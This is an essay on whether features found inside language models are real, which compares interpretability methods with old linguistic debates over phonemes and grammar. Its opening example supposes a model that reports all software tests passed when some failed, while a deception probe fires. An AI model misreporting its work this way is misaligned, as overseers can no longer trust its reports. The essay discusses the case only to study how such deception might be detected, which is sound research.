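# Whether features found in language models are real or artefacts of the analyst's theory

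## The question, and the parts of a language model it concerns

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network. Researchers record the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a text, search those numbers for patterns, and give the patterns names such as "honesty", "deception" or "plural noun". The model uses some of these patterns, while others only suit the researcher's way of describing the model, and it is hard to tell which are which.

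Suppose a company has a language model write up the results of some software tests. The model writes that every test passed, and as it does so, a probe labelled "deception" gives a high reading. The probe is a small classifier that engineers trained on the model's internal numbers, using answers they had sorted into honest and deceptive ones. The high reading could have several explanations. The model may have computed that some tests failed and written the opposite. Most of the deceptive training examples may have come from role-play, so that the probe responds to the tone of fiction. Or the internal numbers may carry some trace of the falsehood that doesn't affect what the model writes.

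A high reading is consistent with all of these. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a probe can detect deceptive reasoning, but hold that researchers must still intervene in the model to find out whether the detection is a false alarm. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this concern in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They analysed a truth probe on a model instructed to answer falsely, and found that the components the probe weighted most were mostly not the ones the model's answer was most sensitive to.

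### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens. A common word is a single token, and a less common one is split into fragments. The Pythia models, a family of small open models built for research, split "upholds" into "up" and "holds", but they have one token for "go" and another for "goes", and nothing in the two token numbers connects the words. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) points out that a model has to memorise hundreds of such pairs. For most common nouns, then, the input contains no plural ending that the model could look for.

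The text passes through a stack of layers, six in Pythia-70m and sixteen in the larger Pythia-1b. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, which has 512 numbers in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger. Layers contain attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and they are the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Neurons work on one token at a time, and each outputs a single number. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next.

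After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". It makes that prediction at the token "cabinet", which is singular, but the verb has to agree with "keys", three tokens earlier. Some information about "keys" must therefore reach the position of "cabinet" and outweigh the influence of the nearer noun.

Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention a neuron in an image classifier that was active for both lipstick and wild boars. Most researchers now look for directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a measure of how far the activation extends in that direction.

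A probe uses labels to find a direction. For example, a researcher collects activations for singular and plural nouns, and a training procedure adjusts the probe's weights until the weighted total of the activations separates the two groups. A property is decodable if some classifier can recover it from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels for training. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, often many thousands, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of entries. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. After training, a person or another language model looks at the passages on which a latent is active and writes a label for it.

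Probes and SAEs read a model's activations without changing its computation. An intervention changes an activation while the model runs, so that the researcher can compare the output with that of an unchanged run. Ablation removes something from the activation, steering adds a direction to it, and an interchange swaps in a value from another input, such as "The key to the cabinet". The model uses a property if the property affects later computation and the output in a way that fits the property. For grammatical number, this means the verb should change its form and little else should change.

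### What "feature" means

Researchers use the word "feature" for at least four things. Some mean a neuron, and others mean a direction in the activations. Papers on SAEs, including Solinsky and Pakhomov's, often use it for any entry in the SAE's dictionary. In work on circuits, which are maps of the parts of a model that together produce one behaviour, a feature can be a node on the map. Barez and colleagues allow a node to be either a feature or a whole component, such as a layer of neurons.

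These habits of speech affect what counts as finding a feature. In *Position*, a paper arguing for stricter causal language in the field, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature by geometry alone, as a direction or a small group of directions, and leave whether it means anything to further evidence. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. A researcher using the geometric definition can therefore report a feature once they have found a direction, whereas one using the second definition must first carry out an intervention.

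In this report, a feature is a property that researchers take a model to represent, usually as a direction in its activations. Neurons and attention heads are referred to as such. An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is called a latent, and is called a feature only once someone has shown that it corresponds to something in the model.

### Four questions in place of one

Joshi and colleagues give "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question that leaves its target unstated. "Is the feature real?" has the same fault. It runs together at least four questions, and different evidence answers each:

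- Is the property decodable from the activations?
- Would another method, or another training run, find the same unit?
- Does the model use it?
- Is the label the right description of what it does?

Taken alone, the company's deception probe is evidence only about whether deception can be decoded from the model's activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions, dividing claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that the activations contain some statistical trace of a property, and the highest is that an account in terms of features predicts results it was not fitted to. The paper warns against assuming that each level implies the next. A classifier can read a property correctly even when the data don't determine which directions the model stores it in, and a feature that people can describe well in words may play no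 part in the computation.

Grammatical number, the property at stake in "The keys to the cabinet are", shows how the answers can differ. There is no serious doubt that it can be decoded. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained simple probes on BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words, and the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the number of nouns and verbs at every layer. This is easy to do, because "key" and "keys" are different tokens and a probe could succeed just by identifying the word. Finding the number of "keys" in the activation at "cabinet" would be more informative, because the model must have moved it there.

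Even then, the model may not use the information. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that is active on all the tokens of a long relative clause whenever the subject before it is plural, as in "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for". The verb that agrees with "birds" comes only after the clause, but a probe could read the subject's number at any token within it. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding that a probe can read functional if the model relies on it and spurious if the model does not. Decodability is necessary for use, since a model cannot use a property that is absent from its activations, but it is not sufficient.

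Another training run may not produce the same unit. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of the model pythia-410m. In each run they looked for the attention head that does most to carry the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. No two runs ended with the same head. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so a different head number alone would mean little, but the layer also varied, across the last third of the network.

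The unit can also change within a single run. The larger pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, when two heads in its last layer contributed most. Later, a head two layers below became the main contributor. The model chose the right verb in 99% of test pairs early on and 95% at the end. The runs therefore share a unit if it is defined as a small set of late heads that handle agreement, but not if it is defined as a head at a fixed position.

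Pythia-1b uses the head it ended up with, though other training runs need not produce the same one. Yao and colleagues built pairs of sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet, differing only in whether the subject was singular or plural. When they copied the activations of this head and 18 neurons from one sentence of a pair into the other, the model's preference between "is" and "are" moved 83% of the way to its preference for the sentence they copied from. Replacing the same activations with average values removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb. Inside the head, a single direction out of 256 accounted for nearly all of the head's effect.

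An effect under intervention can still mislead. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent in Pythia-70m that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog bites", so it looked like a feature for producing plural verbs. Then they examined its unaltered values in the same kind of sentence. The latent followed the number of the nearer noun, "dog", and the model did not use it at all for agreement with "man". The intervention had shown what the model would do if the latent were high, but not what the latent normally does. They concluded that a candidate feature's unaltered values must also fall into separate ranges where the property is present and where it is absent.

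A latent that passes the test of intervention may still have an imprecise label. Several latents in Pythia-70m respond to plural nouns and pass the test. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, resetting any one of three prominent ones to its value for the singular moved the model's verb preference about halfway towards the singular. The label "plural noun" is true of all three, but it misses the differences in which words activate each most strongly. One responds most to words for people and their occupations ("women", "voters", "fishermen"). Another responds most to words for objects, such as "lamps", "locks" and "switches", and presumably "keys" as well. The third responds most to words such as "poems", "churches" and "prophets".

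"Number" is also a doubtful label. Solinsky and Pakhomov found many latents for the plural and hardly any for the singular, both in Pythia-70m and in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The neurons that Yao and colleagues call plural detectors are highly active on plural subjects, but about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns. These models seem to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, whereas grammarians treat number as a property with two values. In BERT, the label also covers two separate encodings. Lasri and colleagues found that the model relies on one for nouns and another for verbs, even though a single probe trained on both reads number almost perfectly.

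Even calling the circuit in pythia-1b an "agreement" circuit slightly overstates what it does. It worked on the original test sentences, on relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia, but failed when Yao and colleagues put an adverb such as "often" before the verb.

### Why linguistics is the comparison

Nobody has observed a phoneme or a rule of grammar directly. Linguists infer them from what people say and which sentences they accept, and more than one grammar may fit the same data. Since the 1930s, linguists and philosophers have argued over what would make such a unit part of a speaker's mind and not only part of a correct description of the language. W. V. Quine, for example, distinguished rules that behaviour fits from rules that guide it. Researchers who study language models have a large advantage over linguists, because they can record and change every number in the system.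 But features are not among those numbers, so researchers have to infer them, as linguists infer rules, from evidence that several accounts may fit.

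## When two linguistic descriptions fit the same data

### Phonemes

A phoneme is a class of speech sounds that count as the same in a given language. English speakers pronounce the *p* in "pin" with a puff of air and the *p* in "spin" without one. No two English words differ only in that puff, so linguists usually put both sounds in one phoneme. They put *p* and *b* in separate phonemes because "pin" and "bin" are different words. A recording picks up the puff of air but not the classes. In the 1930s linguists disagreed about whether speakers have these classes in their minds or linguists invent them to write a language down with few symbols.

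The American linguist Edward Sapir thought that speakers have phonemes in their minds. In "The Psychological Reality of Phonemes" (1933), he drew on mistakes people made while he taught them to write their own languages. One of his students, Tony, spoke Southern Paiute, a language of Utah and Arizona. Sapir asked him to divide the word for "at the water" into syllables. The consonant in the middle is a *v*-like sound made with both lips, but Tony said "pa", paused, and said "pa" again, although nobody pronounces the second syllable with a *p* in that word. In Southern Paiute, a *p* normally turns into the *v*-like sound after a vowel, and Sapir concluded that Tony heard the phoneme and not the sound.

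John Whitney, who spoke the Sarcee language of Alberta, insisted that the words for "this one" and "it makes a sound" were different, although Sapir could hear no reliable difference. Whitney said he felt a *t* at the end of "it makes a sound", then admitted that he could neither hear it nor feel his tongue making it. Sapir decided that Whitney was imagining the *t*, but later found that one does appear in that word before certain suffixes. Whitney had reported the *t* before Sapir's analysis contained one, so he can't have got the idea from the analysis.

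Sapir's students made a mistake that is more troubling for analysts. They spoke English and had just learned to recognise the glottal stop, the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh". When Sapir dictated made-up words ending in a short stressed vowel, some of them wrote a final glottal stop that he had not pronounced. English words don't end in such vowels, and Sapir thought the students were adding a consonant to make the words fit a pattern they knew, using the symbol they had learned most recently.

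W. Freeman Twaddell, in the monograph *On Defining the Phoneme* (1935), denied that Tony and Whitney had shown anything about phonemes in the mind. Southern Paiute also has other *p* sounds after vowels, and Sapir had not reported how Tony wrote those. If Tony wrote *p* for them all, he was only giving one response to several stimuli. Whitney knew other forms of the verb, some with an audible *t*, so he may have been reporting a fact about the word rather than its sounds. Even under this second explanation, Whitney had some grasp of a consonant he didn't pronounce, but it remains open what kind of unit he had grasped.

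Twaddell also doubted that phonemes could be physical classes of sounds. The *p* in "spin" is like the *b* in "bin" in lacking a puff of air, but otherwise resembles the *p* in "pin", and he saw no reason to group it with one rather than the other. He held that the facts were contrasts between whole words, such as "beet", "bit", "bait", "bet" and "bat", and that a phoneme was a fiction linguists used to sum up these contrasts. In his view, it existed only as one side of a relation, just as someone is a brother only in relation to a sibling.

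Later evidence gives some support to Twaddell's caution. Muhlhausler (1983), in *The Reality of Sapir's Psychological Reality of the Phoneme*, examined letters that people in Papua New Guinea had written in Tok Pisin, most of them to a newspaper. If speakers hear phonemes, each writer should have spelled a word consistently, whatever its variations in sound. But one writer spelled "tingting" ("think") as "tigtig", "tingting" and "tintin" in a single letter. Another wrote three words that have a hidden final *t*, ending one with *k*, one with *t* and one with no consonant. Fieldworkers who had tried Sapir's method told Muhlhausler that they began to feel either more stupid or unluckier than Sapir. The letters show that a few well-chosen anecdotes can establish little about speakers in general. They don't refute what Sapir observed in Paiute or Sarcee, because Tok Pisin had no single sound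 system at the time and many of the writers had learned some English spelling.

### Several correct analyses of Mandarin

Even linguists who agreed on all the sounds of a language could disagree about its phonemes. Chao (1934), in *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems*, argued that there may be several correct analyses, each with its own advantages. A well-known case comes from Mandarin. In the modern romanised spelling, the word for "west" is "xi", and its consonant is a little like an English *sh* made further forward on the palate. The *x* sound occurs only before the vowels *i* and *ü* (the vowel of French "tu"). The sounds *s*, *sh* and *h* occur before other vowels but never before these two. (The letter *i* in the spellings "si" and "shi" stands for a different vowel.)

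Since *x* never occurs where *s* does, no pair of Mandarin words can differ only in having one or the other. A linguist can therefore treat *x* as a variety of *s*, write "west" as /si/, and add a rule that *s* becomes *x* before *i* and *ü*. But *x* never occurs where *sh* or *h* does either, so /shi/ and /hi/ work just as well, with a matching rule. Giving *x* its own phoneme avoids the rule but makes the list of phonemes longer. The consonants *j* and *q* present the same choice. As Lu notes, a linguist who goes by where sounds occur could reasonably group *j*, *q* and *x* with any of the other three series. All these analyses predict the same pronunciations.

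Other considerations favour different analyses. The older Western names "Peking" and "Tientsin" preserve a *k* and a *ts* in syllables that now begin with *j*, in "Beijing" and "Tianjin". The history of the language therefore supports one grouping for some words and another for the rest. The romanised spelling that Chao helped to design used the letters of the *sh* series for these sounds.

Some linguists hope to settle such cases with agreed criteria. *From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* (2017) compares four analyses of the Chinese of Chengdu by their economy, their treatment of rhyme, the gaps they leave among possible syllables, and several other measures, and argues that a best solution can be found. Criteria can force a choice, but the choice may have little to do with speakers. In 1941 the American linguist Bernard Bloch adopted the rule that a sound in a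 given position may belong to only one phoneme. In his dialect "balm" had a longer vowel than "bomb", so he needed two phonemes, a long *a* and a short one. "Pod" has a longer vowel than "pot", just as "bid" has a longer vowel than "bit", because of the consonant that follows. But "pod" sounded exactly like "pa'd" (as in "pa'd go if he could"), which has the long *a*. Under his rule, Bloch therefore had to give "pod" and "pot" different vowel phonemes while "bid" and "bit" shared one, and he kept the rule although he regretted losing the parallel.

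In a 1952 review of a textbook by the linguist Zellig Harris, Fred Householder named the two attitudes behind these disputes. A "God's truth" linguist believes that a language has a structure and tries to discover it. A "hocus-pocus" linguist believes that the data have no structure of their own and imposes whatever order is useful. These labels are crude. Twaddell, for example, regarded phonemes as fictions, yet he thought that linguists discover the contrasts between words by objective study. One can likewise hold that where *x* occurs in Mandarin is a fact, while its membership of the *s* family is a convention of description. Similarly, two dictionaries of directions might describe a language model's activations equally well.

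### Competence and performance

From the late 1950s, Noam Chomsky's work moved the dispute from sounds to sentences. A grammar, in his sense, is a finite set of rules that determines which of infinitely many strings of words are sentences and gives each sentence a structure. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he presented such a grammar as an account of what every speaker knows, mostly without being aware of it, and not merely as a neat summary of English.

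Chomsky called this knowledge competence, and the actual use of language performance. Memory, attention and slips of the tongue all affect performance. For example, "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English on his account, but few people can follow it. He attributed the difficulty to limited memory.

Competence can also exceed what a speaker notices. "I had a book stolen" has three readings: a thief took my book, I got someone to steal a book for me, or I had nearly succeeded in stealing one. Most people need prompting to find all three. Chomsky held that the prompting brings out an intuition they already had, rather than teaching them something new about English. The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, but it makes a grammar harder to refute. When people stumble over a sentence that the grammar allows, a linguist can conclude either that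 the grammar is wrong or that the sentence strains the speakers' memory.

### Fitting and guiding

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought Chomsky had claimed more than the evidence could show. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammars, one in the old Latin style and one modern. The grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys from both schools sound alike. Each grammar fits, or correctly describes, the speech of all the boys, but it guides only those who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides people's behaviour only if they know and can state it, so neither grammar guides native speakers of English, even though their speech fits both.

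Chomsky needed an intermediate case, in which speakers follow rules they cannot state. Quine accepted that speakers conform to rules unconsciously, as falling bodies conform to the law of falling bodies. In this sense, English speakers conform to every grammar that allows the right sentences. Quine objected to the further claim that speakers tacitly favour one of these grammars over the others. If any rival would be hopelessly complicated, he argued, linguists can go on choosing the simplest grammar, and the claim about speakers' preferences adds nothing. The claim has content only if some rival grammars differ appreciably and are about equally manageable.

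He put the problem in terms of a string ABC, which one grammar divides into A and BC, and another into AB and C. Take "dogs chase cats", in a tiny language with the nouns "dogs" and "cats" and the verbs "chase" and "fear". Here are two grammars for it:

- Verb-phrase grammar: a sentence is a noun followed by a verb phrase, and a verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun.
- Subject-verb grammar: a sentence is an opening followed by a noun, and an opening is a noun followed by a verb.

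The verb-phrase grammar gives the structure (dogs (chase cats)), and the subject-verb grammar gives ((dogs chase) cats). Both allow the same eight sentences, since each of the three positions has two choices. A linguist who asks speakers which strings are acceptable can't use their answers to choose between the two grammars.

Meaning sometimes settles how to divide a string. "Old car dealer" can mean a dealer in old cars or an elderly dealer in cars, and each meaning goes with a different grouping of the words. But "dogs chase cats" means the same thing whether "chase" is grouped with "dogs" or with "cats". Asking speakers whether "chase cats" is a real unit of the sentence doesn't help either. Quine pointed out that linguists are still looking for a test of what a real unit is, so they would be asking speakers a question that linguists themselves don't yet understand.

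He was more hopeful about evidence from the changes and inferences that speakers accept. English speakers say "Dogs chase cats, and foxes do too", which favours the verb-phrase grammar because "do" stands in for "chase cats". But they can also say "Dogs chase, and foxes fear, cats", where "dogs chase" behaves like a unit. Linguists usually give more weight to the first kind of sentence, though some theories of grammar allow both divisions. Neither sentence refutes either grammar, because a linguist can add rules to each grammar until it covers both sentences. The subject-verb grammar then needs a clumsier rule for "do too", so the choice depends on simplicity.

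Quine agreed that the right units make a grammar simpler. For example, the words "Plato was bald" occur in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald", but they aren't a unit of that sentence, since the bald man is Plato's teacher. A grammar that marks the proper units of a sentence is better for building further sentences. Quine thought this was a good reason for linguists to use such units, but not evidence that speakers prefer them.

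### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky replied that Quine had only described the ordinary condition of science, in which any body of evidence is compatible with more than one theory. In *Rules and Representations* (1980) he compared the linguist to an astronomer who infers the reactions inside the sun from the light that leaves its surface. If the theory is the best available explanation, the astronomer takes the reactions to be real, and nobody asks for a separate proof of their "physical reality". Linguists also have evidence beyond a list of English sentences. If all children start with the same innate capacity for language, a principle that explains facts about Japanese can count for or against an analysis of English.

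Two theories that agree about English sentences may disagree about what children can learn, or about other languages, so evidence could still favour one of two equivalent grammars. But this doesn't answer Quine's second complaint. Martin and Smith (1974) separate two theses in his work on translation. One is that every inference from observation to theory involves guesswork, and the other is that a translation is correct only relative to some manual of translation. Applied to grammar, the second thesis would mean that "chase cats" is a unit relative to one grammar and not relative to another, with no further fact about the speaker that more evidence could reveal.

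The comparison with the sun doesn't answer this complaint. Physicists can say what it would be for hydrogen to fuse inside the sun, even if they never find out whether it does. Chomsky needs a similar account of what it would be for a speaker's mind to treat "chase cats" as a unit. He could say that the mind assembles "chase cats" first and then combines it with "dogs". This would be a definite causal claim that psychologists could test. But it would also be a claim about how people process sentences, and in 1965 Chomsky had denied that his grammar modelled how anyone produces or understands them. So the claim that best answers Quine goes beyond what Chomsky said a grammar was for.

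Researchers who interpret a language model's activations also have to say what pattern of activations would count as treating "chase cats" as a unit, and what effects that pattern would need to have.

### Whether speakers know their grammar

Stephen Stich attacked a different part of Chomsky's position in *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971). He accepted that people know how to speak their language, but denied that they thereby know any interesting facts about it. He considered three kinds of fact that speakers might know: principles common to all human languages, the rules of their own language, and consequences of those rules, such as the ambiguity of "Flying planes can be dangerous".

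Stich's argument depends on the difference between knowing a theory and being described by it. A theory may correctly describe how a child's body will develop in various environments, but the child doesn't know the theory. Chomsky used "theory of language" for both the linguist's account and the child's inborn readiness to learn certain languages, which makes the difference easy to miss. Stich proposed comparing the supposed knowledge of grammar with plain cases of knowledge. People who know a fact have usually thought about it or been aware of it at some time, whereas most speakers have never thought about a rule of grammar. If the two cases differ this much, calling both knowledge should help explain something, and Stich didn't see that it did.

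Gilbert Harman, another critic of Chomsky, had made the more modest suggestion that speakers know a grammar's output (which strings are acceptable and which are ambiguous) but not its rules. Even this is hard to defend on Stich's account, because he treats "grammatical" as a theoretical term. A string is grammatical if the correct grammar classifies it as grammatical. Ordinary speakers have never constructed a grammar, so they are in no position to justify such a judgement.

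These arguments are strong objections to the word "knowledge", and Chomsky himself later used the invented verb "cognize" for the relation between a speaker and a grammar. They are weaker objections to the idea that a grammar describes some mechanism in the speaker, since a body can contain a mechanism for growth without knowing any biology. The part of Stich's argument that is useful in other cases is his point that a correct description of a system's behaviour need not be something the system contains.

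### Grammar as a description of output

In *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2025), Stainton separates the question of what kind of thing linguistics studies from the question of what evidence it should use. The objects of linguistics might be physical, mental, abstract or social. Chomsky took them to be mental. In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), the philosopher Michael Devitt argued that a grammar is about the sentences people speak and write, and that linguistics is not part of psychology.

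One of Devitt's examples is the dance by which a honeybee shows other bees where food is. Biologists can work out the rules of the dance, such as how its angle corresponds to the direction of the food, without knowing what goes on inside the bee. The bee's internal processes only have to respect these rules, which means producing dances that conform to them. Similarly, a pocket calculator respects the laws of addition whether it works in binary or looks up answers in a table. Devitt thought that speakers' minds must respect the grammar of their language, but he saw no good evidence that they represent its rules.

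Respecting a grammar is close to fitting it, so a mind that respects one of the two grammars for "dogs chase cats" also respects the other. Devitt therefore has to find the difference in the sentences themselves, but the sound of "dogs chase cats" doesn't show how the words are grouped. He held that a sentence's structure depends on its relations to speakers and their conventions, much as a coin's value depends on what people do with it rather than on its metal. The question is then which facts about speakers make "chase cats" the unit, and this is very nearly the question Quine asked.

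Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, says Devitt's book repeats objections that Quine and Stich had made by 1972. His main reply is that Devitt attacks a view Chomsky never held. Devitt takes "representing a rule" to mean having something in the mind that is about the rule, as a picture is about a scene. Slezak argues that Chomsky's rules are a mathematical description of an unconscious computation, of the kind common in cognitive science. He traces the idea to Descartes, who suggested that people judge distance by an unconscious calculation from the separation and angle of their two eyes, much as a surveyor measures the distance to a place he can't reach. People can make this calculation without knowing any geometry.

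Slezak is right that a computation needn't contain a statement of its own rules. But Descartes's example also shows that a mathematical description can be correct without specifying how the result is computed. A brain might calculate each distance from the angles, or it might have learned a table that pairs eye positions with distances. The surveyor's formula would describe the judgements correctly in either case, but only the first brain would be doing anything like a surveyor's calculation.

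Slezak also objects that Devitt studies only what speakers produce and neglects the systems that produce it. In 1965 Chomsky wrote that the general dispute over whether linguistics should concern the mind was about goals and interests, not truth. This is partly right, since linguists are free to study either the output or its causes. But a claim that a particular unit helps produce speech is true or false regardless of the linguist's interests.

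### What would count as evidence

Sapir trusted the unguarded mistakes of people who had never studied their own language. Twaddell rejected these mistakes as evidence of anything mental and accepted only observable differences between words. Chomsky would use any fact that helped to choose between theories, including what speakers find acceptable, how children learn language, and how other languages work. Stich also used speakers' judgements, as the main data a grammar should predict, but he did not take them as evidence that speakers know the grammar.

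Quine wanted a difference in how speakers are disposed to behave that goes beyond accepting or rejecting whole sentences. He warned that consistent results would not be enough. In psychologist S. S. Stevens's experiments, people judged whether one sound was twice as loud as another, and their answers followed a regular curve. Quine could not tell whether the curve described their experience of loudness, a shared error in estimating physical volume, or their use of the words "twice as loud".

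He had a higher opinion of an experiment in Geneva on "analytic" sentences, which are supposed to be true by their meaning alone. Researchers there gave people several untitled lists of sentences, one containing only sentences the researchers considered analytic, and asked them to add new sentences to the lists where they belonged. The results were indecisive, but the method avoids the circularity of asking people about a notion that is itself in doubt, because participants didn't need to understand the word "analytic". For "dogs chase cats", researchers could make an untitled list of phrases that linguists accept as units and see whether people add "chase cats" to it more readily than "dogs chase".

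Devitt wrote that the matter would be settled if we could look into the brain and simply see whether it contained representations, as we can look in a book. Slezak quotes this remark as a sign of what is wrong with Devitt's picture, because it treats a representation as something an onlooker could recognise. For Slezak, the evidence for a rule is that the whole computational theory succeeds in explaining speakers' intuitions, which he compares to the judgements people make in perception experiments.

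The two bracketings could still predict different behaviour. If speakers treat "chase cats" as a unit, they might pause before it more often than inside it, or remember it as a whole. Psychologists began to look for such effects in the 1960s. Neither grammar specifies how a grammatical unit would affect pauses or memory, so they had to add an assumption about this.

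## Experiments on whether people use grammatical constructs

In the 1960s and later, psychologists tested whether people use grammatical constructs such as rules and phrases. Each experiment depended on a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects the construct to something measurable.

### Counting transformations

They first tested transformations. In Chomsky's theory at the time, these were the rules that turned each sentence's deep structure, which recorded who did what to whom, into its surface structure, which gave the order of the spoken words. In the early version of the theory, "The old woman was liked by Jane" needed one more transformation than "Jane liked the old woman", and "The old woman was not liked by Jane" needed two more.

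Psychologists assumed that each rule takes the listener some effort, so a sentence is harder to understand when the grammar needs more rules to generate it. Fodor, Bever and Garrett (1968), in *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition*, called this the derivational theory of complexity. It would be true if listeners carried out the grammar's own operations, or performed one mental operation for each of them.

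Early results supported the idea that people carry out grammatical transformations as separate mental steps. In 1964 the psychologists Miller and McKean briefly showed people a sentence and asked them to change it in their heads, for example from active to passive. People pressed a button when they finished, which stopped a timer and brought up a list in which they had to find the new sentence. Making an active sentence negative took 1.13 seconds longer than a task with no change, and making it passive took 1.43 seconds longer. Doing both took 2.74 seconds longer, which is close to the sum of the two.

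The sum is less impressive given what the grammar requires. Fodor and colleagues pointed out that transformations apply only to deep structures, so someone following the grammar to turn a negative sentence into a passive one would have to undo the negative, recover the deep structure and then apply the passive. Producing a negative passive would require the same steps plus restoring the negative, so it should take longer. But it took 1.87 seconds, compared with 3.50 for the plain passive. People seem to have edited the sentence in front of them and found it easier to add one change than to swap one for another.

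In 1965, Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock tested whether grammatical transformations, such as making a sentence passive or turning it into a question, take up space in memory. Participants heard a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, then had to repeat the sentence and as many of the words as they could. The more space the sentence took up in memory, the fewer words they should recall. They recalled an average of 5.27 words after a simple active sentence, between 4.30 and 4.78 after sentences with one transformation, and between 3.48 and 4.02 after sentences with two. Turning an active statement into a question reduced recall by 0.60 of a word, and turning a passive one into a question reduced it by 0.53, so a transformation seemed to take up about the same space wherever it occurred. Sentence length didn't explain the pattern.

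Most of this evidence came from questions, negatives and passives, and the theory fit other constructions badly. "John swims faster than Bob swims" needs fewer transformations than "John swims faster than Bob", which leaves out the second verb, but people found the longer sentence harder to recognise. Researchers found no reliable difference between "John phoned up the girl" and "John phoned the girl up", although the second needs an extra rule.

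Fodor and colleagues tried a more extreme case. They gave students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The shot the soldier the mosquito bit fired missed", and asked for a paraphrase. Another version added two adjectives and began "The first shot the tired soldier". In the grammar of the day, "the tired soldier" came from "the soldier who is tired" through three transformations, so the two adjectives added six transformations. Students who heard the version with adjectives did slightly better than those who heard the original, and students who read it did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Putting "which" and "that" back into the original sentences clearly helped. Fodor and colleagues concluded that listeners use surface clues, such as a relative pronoun between two nouns, to guess who did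 what to whom, rather than running the grammar's rules.

Many psychologists took a 1966 study by Dan Slobin as the decisive evidence. *The role of grammars in models of language use* (Berwick and Weinberg, 1983) describes it in detail. Slobin showed people pictures and timed how long they took to judge whether a sentence described them truly. Passives took longer than actives only when either party could have done the action, as in "John was loved by Mary". "The cookies were smelled by John" took no longer than its active version, since cookies can't smell anything. Both passives involve the same transformation, so the transformation can't be what slowed people down. But when Forster and Olbrei controlled for how plausible the sentences were, passives took longer in general, whether or not either party could have done the action.

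### Which assumption failed

Even if one accepts Slobin's results, it isn't clear what they refute. Fodor and colleagues wrote that such failures could be due to the experiments, the grammar, or the assumptions about how grammar and mental processes interact. They blamed the assumptions. They still believed that listeners recover the structures that a grammar assigns to sentences, and gave up only the idea that listeners do this by following the grammar's own steps.

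The linguist Joan Bresnan changed the grammar instead. Her 1978 theory has no passive transformation. The mental dictionary stores a separate entry for the passive form of a verb, with a template for who did what. Someone who hears "The Messiah was sung by John" looks up "sung" and learns from the template that the Messiah is what John sang. Looking up a passive template takes no longer than looking up an active one, so active and passive sentences should take equally long to understand. Berwick and Weinberg note that if listeners had to derive the passive template from the active one while listening, Bresnan's grammar would predict the same delay as Chomsky's.

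Berwick and Weinberg kept Chomsky's grammar but changed the assumption that the mind performs one operation at a time. They described a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, which builds the deep and surface structures side by side. In "The eggplant was kissed", the parser doesn't make "the eggplant" the subject in the deep structure, because only animate things kiss. Once "was kissed" marks the sentence as passive, the parser attaches the verb and moves "the eggplant" into the object position in a single step, so the sentence takes as many steps as an active one. In "The boy was kissed", the boy could be the one who kisses, so the parser makes "the boy" the subject and later has to retrieve and move it. This extra step reproduces Slobin's result while keeping the passive transformation.

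This was an effective reply to anyone who thought that reaction times had refuted transformations. But Berwick and Weinberg also mention that a small change to the parser, removing its early access to facts such as which verbs need animate subjects, would reproduce Forster and Olbrei's results instead. Because the model can be made to fit either result, neither supports it much. Berwick and Weinberg came to a similar conclusion, that psychologists can't use such experiments to choose between grammars until they have independent evidence about what the mind can compute at once and how long each operation takes.

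Berwick and Weinberg (1985), in *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar*, argued that psychologists need a grammar because linguists choose grammars that children could learn, and it would be odd for people to learn one system and use an unrelated one to understand speech. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it isn't experimental evidence about comprehension.

Relations between the two fields cooled. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, describes how transformational theory changed faster than psychologists could test it, while linguists were reluctant to submit their theories to psychological tests at all. Fortis suspects that Chomsky insisted linguistics could establish psychological reality by its own methods partly to protect the field's independence. The idea behind the derivational theory still has defenders. *Syntacticians have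 effectively used just one kind of probe* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, draws on a review by the linguist Colin Phillips to argue that critics had exaggerated the theory's failures, and suggests that the simpler grammars of recent decades make it worth testing again.

### Misplaced clicks

Other experiments tested the units of a sentence rather than the rules behind them. When people hear a click during a recorded sentence, they are surprisingly bad at saying where it came. In *The psychological reality of linguistic segments* (1965), Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever proposed that listeners take in a sentence in chunks that resist interruption, so a click in the middle of a chunk should seem to come nearer its edge.

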